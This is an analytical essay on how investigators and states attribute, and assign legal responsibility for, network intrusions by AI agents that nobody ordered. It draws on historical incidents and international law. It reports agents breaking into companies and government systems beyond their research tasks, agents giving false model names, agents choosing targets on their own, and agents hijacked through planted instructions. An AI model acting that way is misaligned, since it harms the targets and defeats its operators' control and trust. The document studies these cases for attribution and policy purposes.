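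The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "little black case", the briefcase that connects Russia's leader to its nuclear forces, for the first time, according to the Nuclear Museum. Assessments of the danger differ widely. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rated it 3 out of 10. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports both views.

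Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. In his account, the Russian system is not built to respond to a single missile, and it normally waits for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Officials had motives to stage it. Russia's army was struggling in Chechnya, and a reporter for the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were also trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the armed forces.

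Podvig's version seems more likely, because several Russian accounts agree that officers dismissed the threat within minutes, and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. But few official documents are public, and Podvig relied partly on unnamed sources. In either version, the Russians corrected their mistake without Norway's letter. They watched the rocket head away from Russia, and it fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

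A network intruder has no trajectory to show within minutes where it is going, so a notice from the developer would matter more than Norway's letter did. The notice could get lost just as easily, as OpenAI's email to Australia nearly did.

### NotPetya, Olympic Destroyer and SolarWinds

Three more recent operations had states behind them, and all three were hard to interpret at first.

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It demanded a ransom, so many victims assumed that criminals had sent it. Within a day or two, researchers realised that paying would not restore the files and that the ransom demand was probably meant to disguise sabotage. By then the software had spread through corporate networks far outside Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and even hit Rosneft,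 a Russian state oil company.

The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. The White House described the attack as part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine, called it "reckless and indiscriminate", and responded with sanctions. A government that looked only at the damage to Maersk, in Denmark, or Merck, in the United States, might have concluded that Russia had attacked NATO, to which both countries belong. More likely, the attackers had orders to hit Ukraine and either failed to foresee how far their software would spread or did not care.

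The Olympic Destroyer malware was an attempt to make investigators blame the wrong country. It disabled the Games' website and wireless internet during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some analysts saw links to China. North Korea was an obvious suspect, although it had just sent a high-level delegation to the Games.

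In March the Russian security firm Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged one of the strongest clues pointing to North Korea. Programs often contain a hidden record of the tools that built them. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a North Korean program, but it did not match the code around it. American officials had already told The Washington Post in late February that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020. If South Korea had accused North Korea on the weekend of the attack, it would have relied on evidence Russia had planted. The organisers helped keep the matter calm. They restored their systems by the next morning, confirmed the attack and declined to say who was behind it.

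In the SolarWinds case, people agreed fairly quickly on the likely culprit but disagreed about what the intrusion meant. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers had gone further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war by Russia". Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, objected that American agencies did much the same to other countries.

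On 5 January 2021 four American security agencies said the operation was probably Russian and that they believed its purpose was to gather intelligence. In April the new Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. It still warned that the access would have let the Russians disrupt thousands of systems as well as spy on them. Durbin therefore had reason to be alarmed, even though the agencies were right to judge the operation by what the hackers had done so far. No known sabotage followed, which supports the agencies' reading, but nobody could have been sure in December that none would.

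### What the cases have in common

The comparison below leaves out the two Soviet decisions of 1983. "First fears" means explanations that officials or commentators took seriously, even if they did not all believe them.

| Case | First fears | What it was | Time to a credible explanation | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Teenagers | About three weeks | No visible damage, so investigators had time |
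| Stray U-2, 1962 | A provocation or a nuclear bomber | A navigational error | More than a day | The fighters failed to reach it; Khrushchev wanted a settlement |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A nuclear missile | A research rocket | Minutes | It flew away from Russia |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Criminals | Russian sabotage that spread beyond Ukraine | Days for the purpose; almost eight months for an official accusation | The damage outside Ukraine was mostly financial |
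| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea or China | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks for press reports; over two years for charges | Quick repairs; organisers who accused nobody |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Espionage or something close to war | Espionage, according to US agencies | About three weeks | No known sabotage |

In most of these cases, officials first suspected a country they already had reason to fear. They would probably do the same with a stray agent from a rival's AI company. The cyber cases took much longer to resolve than the rocket case, and investigators could take that time because nobody thought waiting would lose them a war. The U-2 intruded when both sides did fear this, and the incident ended before either leader could do much about it.

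None of the six cases fully matches an intrusion that an AI agent carries out without orders. People deliberately carried out all four cyber operations. The U-2 did stray, but it belonged to an air force, so Kennedy could ground the whole fleet and apologise for it. If an AI company lost track of an agent, its country's president might know less about the agent than the company did, and could not vouch for it in the same way.

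The selection also makes misreadings look safer than they are. These cases are famous because they were alarming and because somebody later released the files or found the culprit. All six ended without a war between the countries involved, although Russia was already fighting in Ukraine when it released NotPetya. But on 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that, according to a later history by the US National Security Agency, never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and within the week Congress had authorised a wider war.

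## How investigators infer who sent an agent

Once investigators found the teenagers behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions in 1998, they could rule out Iraq. Finding the people who run an AI agent may settle much less, because those people may never have told it to enter the network.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as work on three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in. Other analysts combine those findings with intelligence and political context to form competing explanations of the operation. Leaders and senior advisers then judge who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain at each level because they depend less directly on the files and logs.

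Investigators try to identify the machine, the operator and the sponsor, and it helps to keep the three separate. The machine includes the computers involved and, for an agent, the AI model and the software around it. The operator is the person or organisation running them. The sponsor is the state, if any, that wanted the intrusion. Rid and Buchanan give an example that covers all three. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked several break-ins to someone using the name "cpyy", found a real name in registration data, and used that person's online photographs to locate the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai.

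That reasoning works because someone who breaks into foreign networks from a military headquarters is very probably following orders. The same inference is unsafe for an agent, because an investigator could correctly identify the model, the company running it and the company's home state, and still be wrong to conclude that the company or the state chose the target.

The company that built an agent's model may not be the agent's operator. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI when its agent breached GitHub, a platform for storing code. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stressed that the operation was the institute's, not either company's. An investigator who relied only on the models' origin would have blamed two American companies for a breach by a British state body.

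### Recognising the model

Defenders can often tell which model is behind an intrusion from the way it writes. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that seem to hold something valuable, such as access keys for substations. To get the keys, an agent has to state which model it is and write a few short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the researchers compared each text with samples from known models. Another decoy tested the harness, the software that carries out a model's actions. For example, it left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness timed out.

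Using both the stated names and the writing, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs, and the right harness out of four in 92 percent. They then told six models to give a false name. The models nearly always obeyed, and the stated name was right in only 8 percent of runs. The researchers still identified the right model from the writing in 77 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent without the instruction.

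The 77 percent figure probably overstates how well investigators would do in a real intrusion. The researchers already had samples from those models doing the same kind of task in the same harness, and in their main tests the writing alone identified the right model only about half the time or less. A government would have no samples from an unreleased model like the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

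Agents also give false names without being told to. About a third of runs included at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models at some point used the name of the same older version of Claude. In one run, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gave the name of a Google model. An official who found that name in a log during a crisis could accuse the wrong country, even though nobody had intended to deceive.

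### How agents affect the usual clues

Investigators trace the software to the people behind it using clues that Rid and Buchanan described long before agents like these existed. Agents make most of those clues less reliable.

| Clue | What investigators infer from it | Effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Rare code shared by two operations suggests the same authors | Weakens it: agents write new scripts and use the same free programs |
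| Infrastructure | Rented or reused servers lead to accounts and earlier operations | Leaves it alone if a person set up the servers; weakens it if the agent found its own |
| Working hours | Regular hours suggest a time zone | Weakens it: agents can work at any hour |
| Language | Slang, file names and settings suggest where the operator comes from | Weakens it in text the agent wrote; leaves it alone in text the operator wrote |
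| Choice of target | The target suggests who would want to get in | Weakens it badly: the agent may have made the choice |
| Use made of the data | A sale suggests criminals, and diplomatic use suggests a state | Strengthens it: later use counts against an accident |

Rare code used to be among the best clues. Researchers concluded that the same people had written Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* shows how agents can undermine such reasoning. The security company followed two groups that used agents, one that attacked Mexican government bodies, apparently in the campaign that Gambit discovered, and one that attacked financial firms in Brazil. Their agents wrote scripts as needed and otherwise used many of the same hacking programs, so Trend Micro at first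 thought the campaigns might be related. It told them apart mainly because one group left traces of Spanish and the other left traces of Portuguese.

That was a reasonable decision on thin evidence, since a model can write comments in either language on request. Language is more informative in text the operator probably wrote, such as a password or an instruction to the agent, although Rid and Buchanan warned that a skilled attacker can fake that too.

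Investigators have also been warned about relying on working hours. American prosecutors still used them in 2014 against five Chinese officers, whose hacking infrastructure went quiet at night, at weekends and over lunch in Shanghai. An AI agent has no such routine, and an attacker can choose when its software goes quiet. According to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the malicious software prepared for the ministry could sleep outside chosen hours to avoid detection. An attacker who wanted to blend in would probably choose the ministry's office hours, so the timing would not reveal the attacker's own working hours.

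Servers are still a useful clue in a planned operation, because somebody has to rent them. In the Thai case, the agent's configuration data included the Hong Kong address the operator had logged in from. But an agent without orders may use whatever it finds. OpenAI's agents sent traffic through public websites, a stranger's machine and a Portuguese web archive, none of which belonged to the company.

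An agent may pick targets for reasons unrelated to what is on them, so the target is a less reliable guide to the intruder's purpose than it used to be. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a hacker who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek as an agent through software called Hermes. In a session on 7 May 2026, the hacker gave the agent an initial task, and Unit 42 found no further instructions. After failing to break into a program called Langflow, the agent compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a popular tool for automating work, partly because an attack program for it had 258 stars, or endorsements, on GitHub. The agent found about 25,000 systems in China that ran n8n, checked roughly 40 of them, and tried unsuccessfully to break into three.

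Unit 42 believes the hacker lives in Zhuhai, in southern China. An analyst in Beijing who saw only the list of targets might have suspected a foreign enemy. The hacker's manual attacks were more revealing, because they included several days of repeated attempts on one government body in Malaysia.

Investigators can learn more from what happens to stolen data when the intrusion may have been an accident. If a rival's diplomats use a ministry's negotiating position, somebody read what the agent took. But this evidence could take months to emerge, and it wouldn't prove that the intrusion was deliberate, since an official might have exploited one that nobody ordered.

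### What only the developer can see

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that the victim sees what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model sees the account but not what the agent did with the model's answers. To link the agent's actions to an account, they propose planting distinctive text, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The company can then search its records for that text within a short period.

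This might have helped Hugging Face find OpenAI sooner than comparing records did. It would be less useful to a government that suspects a rival's developer, because the company has to answer honestly. Chocron and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that collude with the operator and models that operators run on their own machines.

A developer that ran the agent itself has much more evidence than an account name. The task definition states the agent's goal, and the prompts contain its instructions. The run log lists its actions and their results in order. The reasoning record, the text the model produced while choosing what to do, is weaker evidence because it does not always include what influenced the model's choices.

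An investigator who has the agent's records could look for the first mention of the target. Suppose a ministry's address first appears in a search result six hours into a run, and no earlier instruction names or describes the ministry. If the records are complete and genuine, they are good evidence that nobody told the agent to go there.

Run logs cannot rule out that an official wanted the agent to enter the ministry's network. An intelligence officer might persuade a company to loosen its agents' limits, give them problems whose answers were probably on a rival's servers, and leave an internet connection open. Nobody would have ordered the agent into the ministry, and the log would be authentic. Officials might also hear about a real accident and decide to let it continue. Evidence of either would be in meetings, messages and phone calls, which a run log does not record.

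The developer knows less when a customer runs the agent. It receives only the text that the customer's software sends to the model, and that software could refer to a ministry as "test server 4". The developer may also struggle to identify the customer. The hacker in Unit 42's investigation reached Claude and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary service, which made the activity harder to trace. Even so, OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believed belonged to the campaign when Unit 42 contacted it.

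### How much a denial should count

The target state may have only the developer's word until it sees records. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, can show how much weight to give that word. The state starts with the odds that nobody ordered the intrusion. It multiplies them by the probability that the developer would make the same statement if nobody had ordered the intrusion, divided by the probability that the developer would make it if somebody had.

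A government might start with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, that nobody ordered the intrusion. The developer then says that nobody ordered it. The government thinks a developer would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. Dividing 0.9 by 0.05 gives 18, and multiplying the starting odds by 18 gives 18 to 4, or a chance of about 82 percent.

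Suppose a rival government starts at the same odds but expects a cover story. It thinks it would hear the same denial 60 percent of the time if somebody had ordered the intrusion, so its ratio is only 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, and the chance rises to just 27 percent. The table also shows the results if the developer makes no statement. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Trusting government | Suspicious government |
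|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unordered intrusion at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the denial if the intrusion was unordered | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the denial if somebody ordered it | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Chance of an unordered intrusion after the denial | 82% | 27% |
| Chance of an unordered intrusion if no denial comes | 3% | 6% |

To become as confident as the trusting government, the suspicious government would need further evidence that was 12 times as likely after an accident as after a deception. The developer's logs might provide that evidence if the government believed they were genuine.

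A developer's silence lowers the chance that it is innocent in both cases, and by more for the trusting government, which thinks a guilty developer would hardly ever issue a denial. This assumes that the developer knows about the intrusion. OpenAI was silent at first because it had not realised that its agents were responsible, so a government should treat early silence as weak evidence.

Ties between AI companies and their government could give a rival reason to suspect that a company is covering for the state. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make AI models and related technology available for classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive operations. Neither arrangement shows that a particular intrusion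 was deliberate.

Investigators' starting assumptions also depend partly on policy. Just Security describes an American presidential memorandum of August 2026 that would let approved companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Under the memorandum, officials must presume that such a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A rival state could presume the opposite about American AI companies.

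A formal model can show what a disagreement about attribution depends on. In the example above, the two governments hear the same statement and start from the same odds, but they disagree about how often a guilty party would issue that denial. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) used a model to study when a victim should blame an attacker, and found that the best choice depends partly on what each side believes about the other. Rid and Buchanan argue that nobody can quantify attribution, and they criticise formal models for false precision. They are right that the inputs here are guesses. No public record shows how often states use this cover story, so nobody can say whether 0.6 is too high.

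### False flags and the "runaway agent" story

Analysts detected the forged code record in Olympic Destroyer because it did not match the rest of the program. Agents might produce more consistent forgeries. Conscia, an IT security company, suggests that an operator could tell an agent to copy another group's techniques, naming habits, timing and choice of servers. It also suggests that the agent could behave differently with each victim, so that analysts never see a stable pattern. Conscia presents both as possibilities and does not claim to have observed them.

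A third state might also hijack a company's agent. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that attackers could take over other people's well-meaning agents, for instance by planting instructions in data the agents read. If someone steered an American agent into a Chinese ministry this way, the intrusion would be directed, even though the developer could honestly say that nobody at the company had ordered it. The planted instructions should appear in the run log, where a careful developer might find them.

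A state could instead admit that the agent came from a company on its territory but falsely deny ordering the intrusion. States have long been suspected of hiding behind others in a similar way. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes a series of attacks on the websites of large American banks. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran, and researchers disagreed about whether the claim was true. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians, who they said had worked for companies acting on behalf of the Iranian government.

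A runaway agent would be a more convenient culprit than an invented group. It needs no political motive, and nobody can arrest or question it. The state would not have to forge technical evidence either, because the real evidence would lead to the company.

The story would also require the company to admit serious carelessness and engineers who knew the truth to keep quiet. The target state would ask for the company's logs. The story therefore seems more useful as an excuse to keep ready in case of discovery than as the basis of an operation. There is no public evidence that any state has used it.

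One way to test a claim that an agent ran out of control is to look at the range of its targets. In the known accidents, the targets have been varied. Agents broke into American companies, took over a neglected German wiki and probed the websites of friendly governments for statistics on school bullying. If an agent entered only a rival's ministries, the rival would have good reason to doubt that it was an accident. A state could fake a varied set of targets, but it would have to attack its friends as well. It could more easily hide one deliberate intrusion among a company's real accidents, and the pattern would then mislead investigators.

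Some states may even want their rivals to work out who was behind a disguised operation. An expert at the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, said that very few states can attribute cyber operations with high confidence, and that a state might use such an operation to send a signal to a rival that can trace it. The rival's intelligence service would recognize a threat in what the public heard was an accident. This is a danger for developers, because a government used to looking for such signals could mistake a real accident for one.

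### Whether agents are easier to trace

Agents may make attribution easier. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use many of the same accounts, networks and services. Agents also work by producing text, which the software that runs them often stores. This text often includes reasons that a person might never write down, such as why they chose one server over another. METR could reconstruct why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had left their reasoning and messages behind.

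Agents can also expose the people who use them. The hacker in Unit 42's investigation had taken precautions, such as emptying folders after use and limiting what Codex stored. But Hermes, responding to a command, started a file server in the hacker's home directory and opened it to the internet. Unit 42 found access keys, target lists and session logs there, and concluded that the agent had created evidence that manual work would not have left. Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that "we could see them testing and trying various attacks". Hunt.io got 575 results when it searched for other exposed files like those it had found in the Thai case.

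Even state-sponsored hackers may use an agent that could expose them. As an article in Just Security observes, the Chinese-sponsored group in the 2025 campaign took this risk by using an American company's agent. The group presumably thought the agent's abilities were worth it.

These cases support the optimistic view that investigators can identify the machine and often the operator. But in each case somebody was careless or used a company's service, and a careful state running an open-weight model could avoid doing either.

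The sponsor is harder to identify. Unit 42 had the hacker's aliases, a probable home city and many of the agent's records, but these might not show whether an official had encouraged the work. Governments have usually needed other sources to find that out. Rid and Buchanan cite Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against American agencies discovered in 1998. Investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

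The same methods could help confirm an accident. If a target state intercepted calls in which officials in the developer's home state sounded surprised by the intrusion, those calls would be better evidence than a public denial. Few governments could count on having such an intercept.

All of these methods take time, and Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious crisis, political events may move faster than the investigation. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign, even though it could search its own customers' accounts. A target state would have to wait for a company's records, and its leaders might have to decide what to do before the records arrived.

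## Whether a state answers for an agent that nobody ordered to intrude

Even if investigators establish that an American company's agent broke into a foreign ministry, the United States is not automatically responsible under international law. The main rules come from the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, which adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001 with a commentary on each. International courts treat many of these articles as binding customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

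A state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is legally its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers call the first condition attribution. The same word is used for tracing an intruder, but here it means deciding whose conduct counts as a state's. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Coco and Rotondo, 2025) also begins by separating the types of attribution.

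Unless the particular obligation requires intent, the Commission wrote, only the state's act matters, "independently of any intention". A government therefore cannot clear itself simply by showing that it meant no harm. But if a private company operates the agent, whether the state gave an order usually determines whether the intrusion counts as the state's act.

### When the intrusion is the state's own act

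The International Law Commission wrote that an act of a state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. Software alone therefore cannot commit a wrongful act under the law of state responsibility, so lawyers look at the people who launched the agent, controlled it or failed to stop it.

If an agent intrudes during a private developer's own test, the intrusion is not an act of the developer's home state. Even a state-owned company normally counts as separate from the state, unless it was exercising public powers or the government used its ownership to bring about the conduct. Owning shares in an AI laboratory would not by itself make a government responsible for the laboratory's agents.

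The result changes if the operator is a public body, because under Article 4 a state answers for the official conduct of all its organs, whatever their function or rank. Britain's AI Security Institute is a state body, so the GitHub breach during one of its tests was probably Britain's act in law. The breach would be wrongful only if it also broke an international obligation.

A test under a defence contract is harder to classify. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and funding does not amount to control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for all their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia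 later accepted a looser standard, "overall control" of an armed group, but it was deciding which laws of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

The Commission also excluded conduct that was only incidental to a state's operation and escaped its control. This exclusion fits a stray agent well if a defence ministry paid for a test and left a company to run it. It fits less well if officials supervised the test closely, because a state still answers for people under its effective control when they ignore particular instructions.

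Some contractors might instead fall under Article 5, which covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. In the Commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Companies approved under the American memorandum of August 2026 on operations against foreign criminal groups might qualify, and Just Security found nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents.

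Suppose such a company's agent strayed from a criminal group's servers into a foreign ministry. If the company was exercising governmental authority, Article 7 would apply, and the United States would answer for the intrusion even though it went beyond what officials had approved. But Article 7 does not cover contractors who fall only under Article 8, so the United States would have good reason to argue that the company was an ordinary contractor whose agent had escaped control. It could add that Article 5 applies only when a law specifically confers public authority, which a presidential memorandum might not do.

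A state has much less room to deny responsibility if an AI agent run by its own intelligence agency exceeds its orders. Article 7 makes a state responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. In one case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position and the means it gave them. Spain had defended the same principle in 1898, arguing that otherwise there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. A government trying to interpret an AI agent's intrusion faces the same problem.

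Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities that exceed their authority, and an AI agent is none of these. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, avoids the difficulty by treating the decision to deploy the system as the state's conduct and then asking what that decision caused. Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, similarly argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), however, treats responsibility for partly autonomous systems as an open question. Buchan's approach seems right, since a state could otherwise avoid responsibility for unauthorized intrusions by using AI agents in place of human officers.

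But accidents can happen even when the rule is settled. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, from the Australian Army's research centre, says the core legal issues are not new but warns that autonomy makes unintended breaches more likely. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents built to obey their treaty commitments. This would require agents that reliably respect limits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did not do so in 2026. The proposal also would not cover an agent that a private developer is testing.

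In the remaining case, nobody ordered the intrusion, but the home state keeps and uses the stolen data. Under Article 11, a state answers for private conduct that it later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders decided to keep the hostages, and the International Court of Justice held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

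Quietly reading stolen files probably doesn't count as adopting the theft. The Commission required adoption to be clear and unequivocal, and it distinguished adoption from mere approval. Unlike the occupation of an embassy, the theft would also be over by the time officials received the files. A closer precedent may be the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister called his captors a "volunteer group", but Israel put him on trial, and the Commission thought this might count as adoption. That trial was public, whereas a spy agency would hide its use of a ministry's files. If officials instead told the developer to leave its agent in the ministry's network, they would be directing the intrusion from then on, and Article 8 would apply.

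Article 11 also gives governments a reason to word apologies carefully. The Commission wrote that the article could cover conduct a state had tried to prevent and deeply regretted, if the state clearly accepted responsibility for it. A home state's lawyers would probably advise expressing regret for a company's accident without accepting responsibility, and a suspicious target might find that wording evasive.

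### Which obligation an intrusion breaks

According to another article in Just Security, international law bars states from using AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. States disagree about how much these rules prohibit, and intent matters more under some rules than others.

| Rule | What breaks it | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | For France, any unauthorised entry by a state; Britain denies that a separate rule exists | Probably not |
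| Non-intervention | Coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself | Yes |
| Prohibition on the use of force | Serious harm to people or property and, on a growing view, to computer systems | Disputed |

France has the strictest position on sovereignty. According to a legal guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, France considers "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by a state to be a breach, and Iran has made a similar argument. By that standard, a foreign agency's AI agent would breach French sovereignty as soon as it entered a ministry's network, even if nobody had ordered it to. Britain regards sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, not a rule that a cyber operation can itself break. Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, treats sovereignty as a rule that can be broken, a position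 its experts adopted unanimously and that Germany, the Netherlands and several other states share.

A sovereignty rule would help victims because they would not have to show coercion, which is why its supporters are said to prefer it (Wheatley 2023, *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*). But governments that spy on each other would constantly break it. Kenny (2021) argues in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* that several of France's own operations are incompatible with the French position on sovereignty. A target that invoked this strict rule against a rival might therefore have to explain its own intrusions.

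An accidental intrusion is unlikely to break the rule of non-intervention, because that rule prohibits coercion, and Buchan accepts that coercion has to be intentional. Most of the agents known to have intruded without orders also put no pressure on any government; they were looking for information.

The sharpest disagreement is over the prohibition on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Buchan argues that entering a network is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, even if the intruder leaves behind software capable of an attack. The intrusion might be an unlawful threat of force, but a threat requires intent. On this view, an agent that had only entered a power grid would not have used force against the country.

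Suppose an intelligence agency sent an agent to copy a grid operator's files and the agent cut off the power by mistake, with serious consequences. Most scholars who have considered intent would say that the agency's state had not used force, because it never meant to use force against the target. Buchan thinks that it had, because the harmful effects matter, provided that the state's conduct caused them.

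Both sides cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. An American aircraft hit the embassy by mistake because its crew had an outdated map. China condemned the bombing but did not accuse the United States of breaking Article 2(4), which some scholars take as evidence that an unintended attack does not break it. Buchan points out that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not" and that Russia said it had violated the UN Charter. China's statement shows that it did not think a mistake excused the bombing, but does not identify the rule it thought the United States had broken.

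Buchan has better evidence in recent government statements on cyber operations. None of those he examined made intent a condition, and Australia and New Zealand said they would consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". He also argues that a state's intent is hard to prove, and that requiring it would leave the victims of malfunctioning systems without the protection of Article 2(4).

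This approach could let governments accuse each other of using force after every serious accident. Buchan answers that a state is responsible only for harm it caused, which depends partly on whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. That limit may exclude few accidents in future, because after the incidents of 2026, a government that sent a hacking agent into a network connected to industrial equipment could hardly call a harmful mistake unforeseeable.

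### What a home state must do about a private developer

A home state can also break international law by failing to act. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines because, as the International Law Commission summarised the judgment, Albania "knew, or must have known" about them and failed to warn other states. The court said that control over territory did not by itself prove knowledge, and it inferred Albania's knowledge largely from the close watch Albania kept on the channel.

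This duty is called due diligence. Chatham House (2026) lists it among the rules that apply to hackers who act as proxies for states, but warns that international law has important limits in restraining them. States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A second group added in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps once it learns of such an act, although nobody expects it to monitor all activity on its territory. According to a 2021 UN compendium of national positions, governments still needed to develop "further common understandings" of how international law applies.

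The voluntary norm may not cover a private company's accident, because only states and a few other bodies can commit internationally wrongful acts. The Tallinn Manual avoids this problem by treating due diligence as binding whenever an operation from a state's territory affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences, even if the operator is private. Under the manual, a state can also break this duty if it should have known about the operation. But most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations, and the Medicare break-in would probably not have been serious enough for the due diligence duty to apply.

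In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the home state had little chance to act because OpenAI itself discovered the intrusions only after they had ended.

A target might argue that the American government has known about the danger since the disclosures of July 2026 and should have made developers contain their agents. The Corfu Channel judgment gives that argument only modest support, because it concerned specific mines in one channel. The argument would be stronger if one developer's agents kept escaping and its government did nothing.

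The target has a much better case if it warns the developer's home state while the agent is still inside the target's network. The home state's officials can locate a developer, unlike an anonymous criminal, and order or persuade it to stop the agent. If they ignore the warning, the target can complain about their failure to act and does not need to prove that anyone ordered the intrusion.

### Why hacking laws fit these cases badly

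A government may also want to punish the people responsible, but the lack of intent is a serious obstacle. Australia's government, for example, wanted "urgent advice" on whether the Medicare break-in involved an offence, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had given their model a research question, and nobody seems to have known about the break-in until August. The Code does let a court find that a company had the necessary intent if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors could cite the rule-breaking that an OpenAI team saw in late May, but one warning is weak evidence of such a culture.

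American law has a similar problem because the main federal anti-hacking law and many others require intent, which experts consider a poor fit for AI cases, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees Are a Messy New Legal Frontier*. Ahmed Ghappour of New York Law School, quoted by Sumsub (2026), calls the models "the company's tool" and expects negligence and product liability claims to be more promising when nobody told an agent to break in.

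Negligence claims would depend on what the developer could have foreseen. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expects companies to argue that they took reasonable precautions and could not have predicted what the agent did. A new California law stops them from simply blaming the AI, but leaves other defences open. The claim that such an intrusion was unforeseeable is already becoming harder to make. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in July that the central issue was when, not whether, an agent would go rogue.

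State attorneys general in the United States are trying to use consumer protection law instead. MLex (2026) reports that some observers doubt this law suits an internal test of a product that nobody had bought.

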